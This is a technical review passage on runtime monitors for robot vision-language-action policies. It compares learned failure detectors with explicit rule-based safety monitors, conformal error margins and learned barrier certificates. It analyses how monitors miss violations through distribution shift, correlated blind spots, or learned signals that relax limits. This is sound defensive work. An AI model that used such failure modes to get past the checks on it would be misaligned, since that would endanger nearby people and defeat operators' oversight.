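A detector may keep its stated false-alarm rate in the laboratory but exceed it when conditions change. Xu and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary runs of their towel-folding and cleaning tasks. They then crumpled the towel in the folding task and put a blue spatula next to it, and replaced the towel in the cleaning task with a green one. With most of the scores, the detector now flagged most runs as failures, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds calibrated in the new conditions worked better, but operators must collect successful runs in every new environment before they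 can set them.

Changing the task can have the same effect. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on seen tasks and tested on unseen ones, SAFE exceeded its nominal false-alarm rate on three of five benchmarks. None of the methods they compared stayed within the nominal rate on all five.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to fix this with contrast sets, which are altered versions of ordinary runs. They add distractor objects or clutter, reword the instruction, or do both, and then rerun the policy. They add these new runs to the data for training the detector, calibrating its threshold, or both.

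They report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column shows the version that uses contrast sets for both training and calibration.

| VLA and setting | Flag every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
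| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, but for π0 on the real robot, both score well below the 0.73 that a monitor would get by calling every run a failure (the "Flag every run" column). F1 doesn't count successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone, so flagging every run scores well when failures are common, and 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test runs failed. Even so, SAFE and SAFECAST must have missed many failures to score so low.

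The F1 figures also average over nine threshold settings, with nominal false-alarm rates from 10 to 90%. Few operators would accept most of those settings, so the averages are weak evidence of performance at a rate of 5 or 10%. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report AUC, which rises in all four rows, from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real robot. They compute it from only the same nine settings, so a detector that flags every run scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. Their AUC values are therefore not comparable with those in the SAFE study.

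Simulation can supply some of the missing data. A detector trained entirely on simulated runs and calibrated on altered runs of the real robot did better than one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs. Simulated data is useful because real successes may be scarce. The real calibration data for π0 included only 14 successful ordinary runs and 9 successful altered runs.

Contrast sets cover only the changes that developers think of. If they vary the clutter and the wording but not the lighting, the threshold may still be wrong in the kitchen's evening light. Rajaprakash and colleagues' method improves calibration in practice, but they acknowledge that it does not restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary shifts.

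### Early warnings and types of failure

In most of these statistics, an alarm counts as a detection even if it comes after the failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. They mark the failure by hand, at the moment of an obvious mistake or a stall that calls for intervention. Their detector, VLA-TuG, reads features from a VLA's internal layers, as SAFE does, but they train it on failed runs only up to that moment. Later steps would teach it to recognise runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG scored up to 30% better than the strongest learned competitor on a measure of early detection, and it took under a millisecond per step.

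VLA-TuG's calibration also addresses missed failures. Operators choose a maximum false-alarm rate, a minimum early-detection rate and an acceptable probability that the procedure is wrong. The method looks for thresholds that meet both targets on successful and failed calibration runs. This requires collecting failed runs and marking when each failure began. Podolinsky and colleagues annotated 3,180 episodes for the study.

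When conditions matched the calibration data, both targets held in every experiment where the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57 to 71% for the competing methods. The guarantee did not always hold on unseen tasks, where the false-alarm target was met in 40 to 86% of certified experiments, compared with 0 to 21% for the other methods. The paper's abstract gives the 86% figure for missed detections as well, but its introduction gives it for false alarms only.

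A backup controller needs more than a failure score, because the right correction depends on the type of failure. An arm with a poor grip on a cup might put it down and grasp it again, whereas an arm pushing against a stuck drawer should let go. VLA-TuG therefore also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a grasping failure, a placement failure or a lack of progress. On unseen tasks, its three most likely answers included the true type up to 44% more often than those of a baseline that relies on the most common types. A controller that acted only on the top answer would choose the wrong correction more often than this result suggests, because the measure also counts cases where the true type ranks second or third.

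## Why prefer an explicit monitor to a learned one?

A learned detector may catch a problem that no written rule covers, such as a slipping cup. The main reasons to give an explicit monitor the power to stop the robot arm anyway are traceability, independence, verifiability, change control and responsibility. They are not equally strong, and independence is a better argument for separate sensors than for written rules.

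### Tracing an alarm to its cause

An explicit monitor is better for investigating alarms, because an investigator can judge an alarm only if the record shows what set it off. If the arm breaks the tea rule, the monitor's log can show that the person was 0.46 m away and that the speed stayed above 0.25 m/s for the next 0.3 seconds. A learned detector's log might show a score of 0.61 against a threshold of 0.55. The investigator can recompute that score but cannot tell from it whether the arm was too fast, too close or merely in unfamiliar light.

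The advantage shrinks if someone can take the score apart. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, do this with a detector called MIND. It passes a VLA's internal features through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a sum of a few active components. A component gets a name such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next" if that fact is true almost every time the component is active, and the name counts only if this also holds in new runs. The failure score s is a weighted sum of measurements of how often each named component has been active, so its distance from the average score of successful runs splits exactly into one term per measurement:

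s − s̄ = Σ w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

Here z_j is a measurement, z̄_j is its average in successful runs, and w_j is its weight. The largest terms might show, for example, that the policy was about to close the gripper although "gripper near bowl" had never been active.

In simulation with the VLA π0.5, the named components detected failures as well as the full set of features did, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs instead of 6%. The explanations, short notes that a language model wrote from each record, were much less reliable. They gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and for 3 of 8 on a physical robot. An investigator would get an exact account of the arithmetic but often the wrong explanation for the failure. The notes also don't state any limit on the robot's behavior. "The policy never represented the bowl as grasped" describes an unsuccessful run, but it doesn't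 establish that the robot did anything it was forbidden to do.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad habits and could cause serious harm, and that developers should build models that people can interpret from the start. A separate explanation is hard to trust because, unless it captures everything the opaque model does, it will sometimes disagree with the model, and the incident under investigation may be one of those times. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes decisions such as online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one missed case may be too many.

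MIND's breakdown splits the score itself into components without using a second model, so its numbers cannot disagree with the score. The names given to the components can still be wrong. When Ahmed and colleagues forced a π0.5 component named for movement in one direction to be active, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%.

Another reply concerns accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* recommends an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and accepts an opaque model where absolutely necessary. A readable rule can compare a distance with a limit with no loss of accuracy, but nobody has a readable rule that matches a trained network at finding a person in a cluttered camera image. Rudin's argument is therefore persuasive for the limit check, but much less so for the perception that supplies the distance.

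### Shared causes of failure

A monitor is meant to catch the faults that training left in the policy, so it should depend as little as possible on what training produced. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that, for AI systems in general, monitoring should ideally be decorrelated with the techniques used in training. A detector that reads the policy's own features violates this principle. Glare that corrupts those features may cause the policy to err and also cause the detector to miss the error.

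Experiments support this worry only in part. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success from 57 to 17 out of 100 simulated runs. A simple detector on one internal layer could still pick out the steps just before a failure, with an AUC of 0.972, so the layer's features still contained a warning. However, the detector's training runs had the same occlusion, tasks and starting positions as the test runs. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead, the AUC fell to 0.689. The detector also averaged 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images, though some may have been justified, since the policy often failed on those too.

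*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that use different inputs on six simulated tasks. The AUCs of two detectors that check camera images for novelty fell from about 0.88 to about 0.66 on tasks outside their training. SAFE, which uses the policy's features, fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. Using inputs other than the policy's features therefore did not help in this comparison. However, SAFE had the advantage of training on failed runs, and a detector that used the same features but trained only on successful runs fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

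An explicit monitor isn't automatically independent of the policy, because it may use the same cameras. A camera fault could then defeat both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A learned detector with its own radar could well be more independent.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their misses coincide, both miss 10% and the second monitor adds nothing. For a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both miss is

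0.01 + 0.09ρ

If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same violation 5.5% of the time. An ordinary blind spot can produce a correlation about this high. Suppose that in 5% of violations the person stands where neither monitor's camera can see them. To miss 10% overall, each monitor must miss about 5.3% of the other violations. Even if those other misses are independent, both monitors miss about 5.3% of all violations, more than five times the 1% expected if all their misses were independent.

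Separately developed models may also share more errors than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither study involved robots or measured missed hazards, but VLAs and some of the monitors that check them are built on vision-language models trained on web data. If two monitors each missed 10% of hazards and their misses had a correlation of 0.78, about 8% of hazards would get past both.

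Combining detectors that look for different kinds of failure can catch more failures than using one alone. *Physical AI* reports that Agia's pairing of STAC with a vision-language model found 18% more failures than either alone. Agia cautions that the two kinds of failure these detectors target, erratic behaviour and lack of progress, may not cover everything. A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor independently raises a false alarm in 10% of safe runs, 19% of safe runs will trigger at least one.

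Operators can't compare the two monitors' alarms to learn how often both miss the same violation, because those violations trigger no alarm. They need a human observer or another sensor to detect them. The independence argument is a good reason to give a monitor its own sensors and processor, whether its rule is explicit or learned.

### What a proof or an exhaustive test covers

A tester can check every case of a small program if its intended behaviour is stated exactly. At ten readings a second, the past form of the tea rule depends on whether the person was near 0.3 seconds ago and whether the arm was slow at each of the four readings from then until now. These five yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations, and the only violation is when the person was near and the arm was fast at all four readings. A tester can try all 32, then test values around the thresholds for "near" and "slow". For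 rules with more states, model checking automates the search and, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, either confirms the rule or produces a counterexample. By contrast, a detector that reads one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256^150,528 possible inputs, too many to test individually.

Learned monitors can also be small, so the real difference is what an engineer can prove about them. The detector that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose is a single linear formula that estimates, from the policy's features, what fraction of the task remains. If a tea delivery normally takes 20 seconds, half should remain after 10. If the formula gives 0.8 instead, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds its threshold. An engineer could verify that arithmetic as easily as the tea rule, but could not prove that the estimate is right or that a lag of 0.3 means failure,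 because only test runs can establish either.

The tea rule has the same problem one step earlier, because the 32 cases don't show that the recorded distance was correct or that half a metre was enough. Verification covers only the step from recorded values to verdict. The explicit monitor has a clear advantage in that step because its rule defines the right verdict.

### Reviewing a change

Operators will eventually want to change a monitor, and someone should check the change before it reaches the robot. Suppose they raise the distance in the tea rule from 0.5 m to 0.91 m. The reviewer sees one new number and can work out its effect. The rule now applies at more moments, so some recorded runs that passed will now fail, and all the runs that failed will still fail.

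Retraining a detector can change any of its verdicts in either direction. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports a similarly mixed result for a controller retrained on its known failures. The new version failed much less often on the runway that supplied its training data, but on another runway it did better in some areas and worse in others. A detector that reads the policy's features may also need retraining whenever the policy does, whereas the tea rule refers only to distance and speed.

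Operators can reduce this problem by running the old and new detectors on the same recordings and listing every verdict that differs, though the list doesn't cover situations they haven't recorded. They can also change a detector's alarm threshold without retraining it, and that change is as easy to review as a change to the tea rule.

However, explicit rules can become wrong without anyone editing them. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that keeps a vehicle further from each obstacle than its braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. The same formula applies to the arm. If worn brakes deliver only two thirds of their original force, the arm needs 13.5 cm to stop from 0.6 m/s, but the shield still allows for 9 cm.

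Stolz and colleagues link the shield's parameters to engineering models of the vehicle, so a fixed calculation updates the shield when the vehicle's mass or braking force changes. The learned controller has no such calculation, so developers have to fine-tune, retrain or redesign it, then test whether it meets chosen performance thresholds. This favours the explicit component, provided someone notices a change such as worn brakes and enters the new value.

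### Responsibility for the limit

Setting a safety limit means accepting a risk on behalf of other people, so an identifiable person should be accountable for it. With a written rule, an engineer can sign off on a limit of 0.91 m and on the walking speed and stopping time used to calculate it. A learned detector's weights are set by training, so no one chooses them individually.

The engineer who signs the tea rule can work out from it how the monitor will respond to a particular approach. A learned detector can also have signatories, since people choose its training data and alarm threshold and somebody approves its release. But they approve a statistic, such as the share of failures it caught in tests, and cannot work out from that how the detector will respond to a particular approach.

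An engineer could just as easily have signed off on the dangerous 0.5 m, so a signature doesn't make a rule right. Some readable rules also have no signatory. In *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4o writes new monitoring code for each stage of a task, such as a check that a pan stays within 15 degrees of level. An investigator could read that code afterwards, but no person approved the 15 degrees before the robot moved. Readable rules make informed approval possible, but responsibility depends on having a procedure for that approval.

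### A written rule fed by learned perception

All five arguments look weaker when a neural network supplies the distance. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this type. A trained network estimates safety quantities from images, and ordinary code then computes the robustness of an STL formula from them. The code only takes minima and maxima, so it cannot amplify errors. If every estimated margin is within 5 cm of the truth, the computed robustness is too. Operators can also write new formulas over the same quantities without retraining the network.

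The formula stays readable, but the step from the image to "0.56 m" is as opaque as any failure score. However, a distance has a meaning outside the network, so the investigator can check it with a radar reading or a tape measure, while no instrument measures the true value of a failure score. The explicit rule therefore keeps an advantage when its quantities are physical, but a smaller one when it relies on a judgement such as "dangerous handover", where people looking at the same image may disagree.

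Monitors also differ in how much of the rule the network evaluates. In one of Hoxha and colleagues' designs, the network estimates only the current values, and code combines them over time. In the other, the network directly estimates the result of a whole time condition, such as the smallest distance over a recent period. The second design gave guaranteed bounds up to four times tighter over long periods, but it leaves an investigator with fewer plain measurements to check.

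### The case for learned checks

An explicit monitor cannot respond to a hazard that nobody wrote down, and Xu and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to list every way a robot can fail. A learned detector can work from raw images, so its developers don't have to define and measure "slipping" or "crumpled". Liu and colleagues tested their image-based detector on a real robot and report balanced accuracies of 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates.

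Even when engineers can write an explicit rule, doing so takes work. To detect collisions, they can compare the forces on a robot's joints with those a physical model predicts. According to *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025), such methods need extensive modelling and threshold tuning and are sensitive to noise, which led researchers to train networks instead. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) explains that a fixed threshold has to be high enough to ignore the forces of the robot's own movement, so it reacts late to a real collision. A threshold that varies with quantities such as joint speed detected collisions 14 milliseconds sooner on average. Engineers can still read the formula for this threshold, so they can sometimes improve an explicit monitor without replacing it with a learned one.

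Developers can also validate a learned monitor statistically. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 real-world trials of a packing task, in which a learned monitor caught 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery without cause. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15.

If results like these hold up, measured reliability could matter more than readability. Suppose the learned monitor misses 5 of 100 dangerous approaches and the readable one misses 20, with equal numbers of false alarms. The person at the counter is safer with the learned monitor, and being able to read the other monitor's rule doesn't make up for the additional burns. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) offers measures for comparing monitors by the safety they add, the hazard that remains, and the useful operation lost. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together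 with the interventions they trigger, since predicting a failure accurately doesn't guarantee that anyone can still prevent it.

This is the most serious objection to preferring explicit monitors, which do need measuring too. Proving the tea rule's code correct doesn't show how often the camera misses a person. But enough evidence is hard to get. If a monitor catches 15 of 18 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 59 to 96%. To show with the same confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of violations, testers would need about 300 violations without a miss, under conditions like those of actual use. Few operators will have that many recordings of a robot endangering people. Until they do, a limit derived from stopping distances has a justification that a new detector lacks.

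### Comparisons on the same task

Direct comparisons are rare. The closest is by Zhou and colleagues, who compared task success rates under deliberate disturbances using their monitoring code and using DoReMi, a method that repeatedly queries a vision-language model to check whether the task is going wrong.

| Task | DoReMi | Monitoring code |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, someone moves the object during the grasp | 67–87% | 93–97% |
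| Real robot, someone takes the object from its hand | 60–77% | 90–97% |
| Simulation, stack blocks with the largest placement errors | 40% | 63% |
| Simulation, sweep half the blocks | 17% | 75% |
| Simulation, pour tea | 0% | 30–40% |

In the tea task, the disturbances tilted the teapot. The code calculated the teapot's angle, whereas the vision-language model could hardly judge the tilt from a single image. Its mistakes made the controller succeed less often than it did with no monitor, when it succeeded in 10 to 20% of disturbed runs.

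These results give qualified support for explicit checks of geometry. Success depends on how the robot replans as well as on detection, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure detection accuracy. DoReMi uses a general-purpose model rather than a detector trained on the robot's own failures. The monitoring code also relied on learned networks to find and track the objects. In a book-shelving task, average success fell from 65% to 40% when the system used only the front camera to set up its checks, although the code-writing method was the same.

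Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite for a cruder rule, which raised an alarm when a run exceeded a time limit that 95% of successful runs would meet. The rule is fully readable, but it can't raise an alarm until the limit has passed. Its alarms came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for MIND.

Neither comparison involves a safety limit such as the tea rule. No published test appears to compare an explicit safety monitor with a trained failure detector on the same robot by counting how many of the same violations each one misses.

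### Enforcing a limit and noticing trouble

The case for explicit monitors is strongest for deciding when a robot has reached a hard limit and enforcing the response. People can agree on the limit beforehand, test the code that applies it and check each decision against recorded values. A learned detector should not be able to relax such a limit, however confident its score, because an investigator would then have no stated condition to judge the decision against.

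These arguments don't justify ignoring a learned detector's warnings. The tea rule doesn't cover a slipping cup, but a detector that detects the slip can signal the arm to slow down or put the cup on the counter, and a false alarm only delays the tea.

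## How can learned uncertainty signals be combined with formal constraints?

A learned component makes errors, but engineers can often measure how large those errors tend to be and allow for them in a written rule. They can subtract an error margin from the quantities the rule uses, or put a margin on a forecast of how the run will continue. They can also let a learned signal tighten the rule but never relax it. If the rule itself contains a learned function, such as a learned barrier function, engineers can test during each run whether that function still behaves as it should. In all four designs, an investigator can recompute some steps, while others depend on data.

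### Subtracting an error margin from each distance

Suppose a neural network estimates the distance d in the tea rule from camera images. To measure its error, the operators record 19 approaches in which a laser also measures the true distance. Overestimates are the dangerous errors because they make the person seem further away. The operators note the largest overestimate in each approach and take the 18th smallest of these 19 values, which is 0.10 m. This conformal procedure also sets alarm thresholds for failure scores. In a new approach under the same conditions, the probability that the estimate is ever more than 0.10 m too high is at most 10%.

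The monitor now subtracts 0.10 m from every distance before it applies the rule.

| t (s) | Estimated d (m) | d − 0.10 (m) | Largest 0.25 − v in the next 0.3 s | Robustness before | Robustness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

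The run that used to pass now counts as a violation. The person may have been only 0.48 m away at 0.1 s, so the arm had to slow to 0.25 m/s by 0.4 s, but it was still moving at 0.31 m/s at that deadline, when the monitor reports the violation. The person may also have been 0.58 m away, so the verdict means only that the monitor could not rule out a violation. For speeds, the margin must be added rather than subtracted, and adding 0.04 m/s to each speed would also turn the close call at 0.2 s into a violation.

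In this rule, subtracting 0.10 m from the distance has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 m. The operators should still record the 0.5 m and the 0.10 m separately, so that an investigator can tell how much of the 0.6 m allows for perception errors.

A rule with several estimated quantities needs several margins, and each could be too small. Hoxha and colleagues calibrate them all at once. They divide each overestimate by a scale chosen for its quantity and keep the largest result from each calibration run. They rank these results to get one multiplier, which sets the margins for all the quantities. Robustness combines the quantities through minima and maxima, so if none of them is overestimated, robustness isn't either. The same calibration therefore covers every formula that operators later write over a fixed set of quantities and time windows.

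The size of the margin depends heavily on whether the guarantee covers a single moment or the whole run. Hoxha and colleagues tested their monitors on overhead images of a simulated robot crossing the paths of three pedestrians, with 1,000 calibration runs. One rule required enough room in front of the robot throughout the last four steps. When the bound had to hold at one randomly chosen moment per run, the margin was 0.39, and the monitor could confirm the rule at 97% of moments. When it had to hold at every moment, the margin rose to 5.82, and the monitor could confirm the rule only half the time, although the robot almost always complied. People near a robot arm need the bound that holds throughout the run, since an injury can happen at any moment.

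The results were similar for Waymo's recordings of road traffic, which Hoxha and colleagues converted into simple bird's-eye images. The bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. But while vehicles satisfied one rule at 62% of moments, the monitor could confirm this at 33% of moments with the weaker guarantee and at 4% with the stronger one.

An investigator can use the logged estimates to repeat the subtraction and reapply the formula, and can repeat the ranking if the operators kept the 19 errors. But these calculations cannot establish whether those 19 approaches resembled the one in which the tea scalded someone.

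### Sensors with known error limits

For some sensors, engineers can state a hard limit on the error, so they do not need a statistical margin. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) use such limits to monitor a robot arm with RLola, an extension of the RTLola tool for imprecise readings. Their error model distinguishes a constant offset, such as one caused by poor calibration, from small errors that vary between readings.

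The distinction between constant offset and varying error matters when a rule combines readings. Suppose a radar's offset is at most 8 cm and its varying error at most 2 cm, and the monitor computes approach speed from two distances measured 0.1 seconds apart. The offset is the same in both readings, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference can be wrong by at most 4 cm, and the speed by 0.4 m/s. If the monitor instead treated each distance as uncertain by 10 cm, it would have to allow for an error of 20 cm in the difference and 2 m/s in the speed, which would make the result useless.

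RLola keeps track of such shared errors with a zonotope, a set of possible values described by a centre and a list of error terms:

Z = { c + d₁g₁ + … + d_k g_k : every d_i between −1 and 1 }

Each vector g_i gives the direction and size of one error, and d_i is its unknown actual strength. An offset has the same d_i in every reading. New readings add terms, so the monitor must regularly replace the list with a shorter one that covers at least the same possibilities. Any extra possibilities it covers can cause false alarms, but they cannot make the monitor miss a real violation.

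Several methods can shorten the list, and the best choice changes during a run. Krsmanović and colleagues trained small neural networks to choose among four of them. They tested the monitor on a simulated five-joint arm that had to stay out of a forbidden zone. At one memory limit, the best single method raised false alarms at 29.7% of the moments without a violation, and a vote among three networks reduced this to 1.9%. A search that looked only one step ahead did almost as well, at 2.0%, so most of the benefit came from switching between methods. The networks' main advantage was choosing faster than longer searches. No monitor missed a violation in about 700,000 monitored events, as the method guarantees.

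This guarantee holds whatever the networks choose, because each of the four methods is safe whenever a network picks it. It still depends on the error limits, which an investigator can check against the sensor's data sheet and test reports. A camera network has no comparable limit, because it may fail to detect the person at all.

### Predicting the rest of the approach

A margin on current readings does not produce an earlier verdict. The tea monitor can forecast the arm's speed, as it did with the crude model that assumes steady braking, but that forecast has no stated error rate. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to state one. As Hoxha and colleagues describe the approach, a model predicts the robustness of a formula, and conformal prediction turns the prediction into a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability.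 The method does not assume that the next state depends only on the present one, which would be a poor assumption for a person walking toward a destination.

At t = 0.3 s, the crude model predicts speeds of 0.29 and 0.16 m/s for the next two readings. The predicted robustness at t = 0.2 s is therefore 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, while the true value will be 0.03. The operators ran the same model on 19 recorded approaches and noted how far each predicted robustness exceeded the true value. If the 18th smallest excess is 0.08, the lower bound is 0.01, and the monitor can already report at 0.3 s that the arm is expected to comply. If that excess is 0.12, the bound is −0.03 and the backup controller should take over.

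The margins can also go on the predicted path itself. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that considers every path within the margins and takes the lowest robustness among them:

ρ_min = smallest ρ(x) over all paths x within the margins

A negative ρ_min triggers an override. If the margins on the two predicted speeds are 0.05 and 0.12 m/s, the speeds could be as high as 0.34 and 0.28 m/s. Both are above the limit, so ρ_min is −0.03. An investigator can see from the path which predicted moment caused the override. The operators can use the same margins for other formulas.

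However, the margins along the path must all hold at once. If the operators accept a total error rate of 10% and split it evenly between two predicted moments, each moment is allowed only 5% and needs a wider margin. Splitting the rate among many values makes the margins much wider. In Hoxha and colleagues' pedestrian test, a comparison method that did this needed a margin of 3.76 for the rule, while their method needed 0.39.

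The resulting lower bound on robustness limits false reassurance, whereas the thresholds in most failure detectors limit false alarms. But the guarantee covers the share of all approaches in which a reassuring prediction is wrong, and violations may be rare enough for a monitor to meet that limit while missing all of them. If the arm breaks the rule in 10 of 1,000 approaches, a monitor that never raised an alarm would miss all 10 violations but be wrong in only 1% of approaches, which is within a 10% error limit.

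The error rate must be well below the violation rate to be useful here. At an error rate of 0.5%, the monitor could miss an average of at most 5 of the 10 violations. The operators would need at least 199 calibration approaches to set that bound, and at least 999 for an error rate of 0.1%.

If a monitor makes a new prediction ten times a second, each one can be wrong, so a guarantee for a single prediction does not cover the whole run. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that the guarantees of conformal monitors for STL hold only on average or in the long run and do not control false alarms at every possible stopping time. To cover the whole run, operators can calibrate on the worst prediction error in each run, but this widens the margin.

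### When the kitchen differs from the calibration runs

Conformal margins rely on new runs resembling the calibration runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption. The operators set a limit on how much the new conditions may differ, measured by an f-divergence, and the method widens the margins to cover every change within that limit.

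The simplest such measure is total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can change. If it is at most 4 percentage points, a margin that held in 90% of calibration runs holds in at least 86% of new ones. To keep 90%, the operators calibrate at 94%. With 19 approaches, the required rank is 20 × 0.94 = 18.8, rounded up to 19, so the margin is now the largest recorded error. At 6 points the rank would be 20, so they would need more than 19 recordings. At 10 points no finite margin guarantees 90%, because all the new failures could come from a type of run that the calibration never included.

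Operators who know what has changed can reweight the old calibration data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more or less likely each trajectory is in the new conditions and weight it accordingly. For example, if evening approaches made up 10% of the calibration data but now make up half of all approaches, each evening recording would get a weight of 5 and each daytime recording a weight of about 0.56. If the calibration data had no evening approaches, there would be no evening recordings to reweight. The paper uses this method to learn STL formulas from data, so its results don't show how well a monitor would work while a robot is running.

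An investigator can recompute the prediction, the ranking and the widened margin if the operators kept the model and the calibration file. The limit of 4 percentage points is harder to check, because the operators chose it and a small set of calibration runs cannot show that a new kitchen stays within it. The monitor's interventions can also change how the robot moves afterward, making new runs less like the recordings.

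### Learned signals that can only tighten a rule

A failure score or a measure of disagreement between action chunks may have no calibrated connection to distance or speed. Operators can still use it safely by limiting what it can do. Let v_rule be the speed limit from the written rule and v_learned a limit from the learned signal. The robot then applies

v_allowed = the smaller of v_rule and v_learned

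The allowed speed never exceeds the written limit, whatever the network outputs. For the arm with the tea, the distance-dependent limit at 0.5 m is 0.34 m/s before allowances. A detector can lower this to 0.17 m/s if its output suggests that the cup is slipping, and the limit stays at 0.34 m/s if it detects no problem. If the detector crashes and produces no score, the code should still apply the written limit, and preferably treat the missing score as an alarm.

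The same restriction must apply to ending a stop. The detector may cancel a stop that it requested, but it must not restart the arm after a stop that the written rule required.

The main harm from false alarms is lost time. If the arm makes 200 deliveries a day and a detector raises a false alarm in 10% of successful ones, the arm will stop needlessly about 20 times. If someone has to walk over and restart it each time, at two minutes per stop, this takes 40 minutes a day. Slowing down would lose less time, because halving the arm's speed for an entire 20-second delivery adds 20 seconds, or less than seven minutes for 20 false alarms. Operators could therefore use two thresholds on the same score, with a 10% false-alarm rate for slowing down and a 1% rate for stopping. The stricter threshold needs at least 99 calibration runs and would cause about two needless stops a day.

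The speed limit is supposed to protect people from the learned policy's mistakes, and letting a learned signal relax it exposes them to the same kind of mistake. Suppose the arm often slows down for a coat on a chair, so operators allow a network to lift the limit when it is confident that the object is not a person. If a person is near the arm in 50 deliveries a day and the network mistakes them for a coat 1% of the time, the arm will pass someone at full speed about once every two days.

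A learned component can still weaken the rule despite this restriction. If a network supplies the distance and fails to detect the person, the effect is the same as lifting the limit. The operators can apply the same principle to the rule's inputs by using the smallest distance that any sensor reports. A camera network can then add a person that the radar missed, but it cannot remove one that the radar detected. However, more sensors will produce more false detections, and the rule will not account for a person whom every sensor misses.

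Tightening a constraint can also create a hazard, for example by causing a sudden stop. The learned signal should therefore trigger the backup controller, which determines how to brake, rather than cut the power directly. When the speed limit is lowered, the arm needs time to slow down.

No published test of a robot arm appears to have measured the effect of this division of authority on its own, though Krsmanović and colleagues built a similar restriction into their monitor. Their networks can cause more false alarms but cannot make the monitor miss a violation.

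An investigator can audit this design with very little insight into the detector. The log should contain both limits and the speed the arm was allowed, so that comparing them shows whether the learned signal ever raised the limit. The false alarm rate and the number of extra hazards the detector catches still have to be measured on test data.

### Testing a learned barrier certificate during a run

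Sometimes the safety condition itself is learned, as when a neural network serves as a barrier function. Training does not prove that such a function is valid, so Cao and colleagues test it against the robot's actual behavior.

Their function B differs from the h of a barrier filter in that it increases with danger. It is never negative inside or outside the safe set, and it is at least 1 everywhere outside. Within the safe set, it must not rise on average from one step to the next:

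E[ B(next state) | current state ] ≤ B(current state)

If all these conditions hold, the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe set is at most the value of B at the starting state. For example, a run that starts where B = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of staying in the safe set.

Because the robot's motion contains random variation, B may rise in a single step without breaking the condition. Cao and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence in the manner of a gambler betting that B will rise. The evidence M starts at 1, and each step multiplies it:

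M_new = M_old × (1 + λ × increase in B)

The bet λ must be chosen before the next value of B is known. Suppose B is 0.05 and the bet is 20. The evidence is then multiplied by 1 + 20 × 0.005 = 1.1 if B rises by 0.005, and by 0.9 if B falls by the same amount. The bet may never exceed 1/B, because a larger bet would make the evidence negative if B fell to zero.

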